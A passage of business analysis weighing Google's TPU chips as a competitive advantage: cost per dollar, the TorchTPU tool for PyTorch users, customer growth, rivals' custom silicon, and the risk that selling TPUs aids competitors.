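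The real saving may be of a similar size. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported up to 50% better performance per dollar when running models on TPUs. At best, then, a job that costs $100 on the competing chips would cost about $67. That figure is for running a finished model, not training one. For training, the best evidence is Gemini 3, which Google trained entirely on TPUs, as SemiAnalysis pointed out.

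In November 2025 the usual objection was that few companies could take advantage of Google's TPUs. The chief executive of the start-up Doubleword told 财富中文网 that TPUs mainly attracted a handful of companies with enormous computing needs, such as Meta and Anthropic, and tied them to Google's cloud. Nvidia's chips were more flexible, and Nvidia said it was a generation ahead of its competitors.

The objection has weakened since then. In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU, which it developed with Meta's PyTorch team. TorchTPU lets programmers who use the popular PyTorch software move to TPUs without rewriting most of their code. By November Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, including banks, retailers and universities, according to 凤凰网.

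Rivals are also designing their own chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* argues that by mid-2026 Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had each closed the gap with Google in chips, power and models. That seems premature, at least for Meta, which does not plan to deploy its flagship chip on a large scale until late 2027. Google was already on its eighth generation of TPUs in 2026, and its lead over OpenAI is clearest in chips.

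The summer of 2026 is better evidence against the cost argument. Google had cheap chips the whole time Gemini was falling behind, so cheap chips were clearly not enough to keep Gemini in front. If SemiAnalysis was right that Google allocated computing power poorly, the problem was partly that too few of those chips went to the people who could improve the model.

Selling TPUs also gives Gemini's competitors part of the advantage. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to overtake DeepMind as the largest user of TPUs by 2029, and SemiAnalysis has named OpenAI as a potential customer. Google would still earn a margin on every chip it sold them, but OpenAI could train its models on the same hardware as Gemini.
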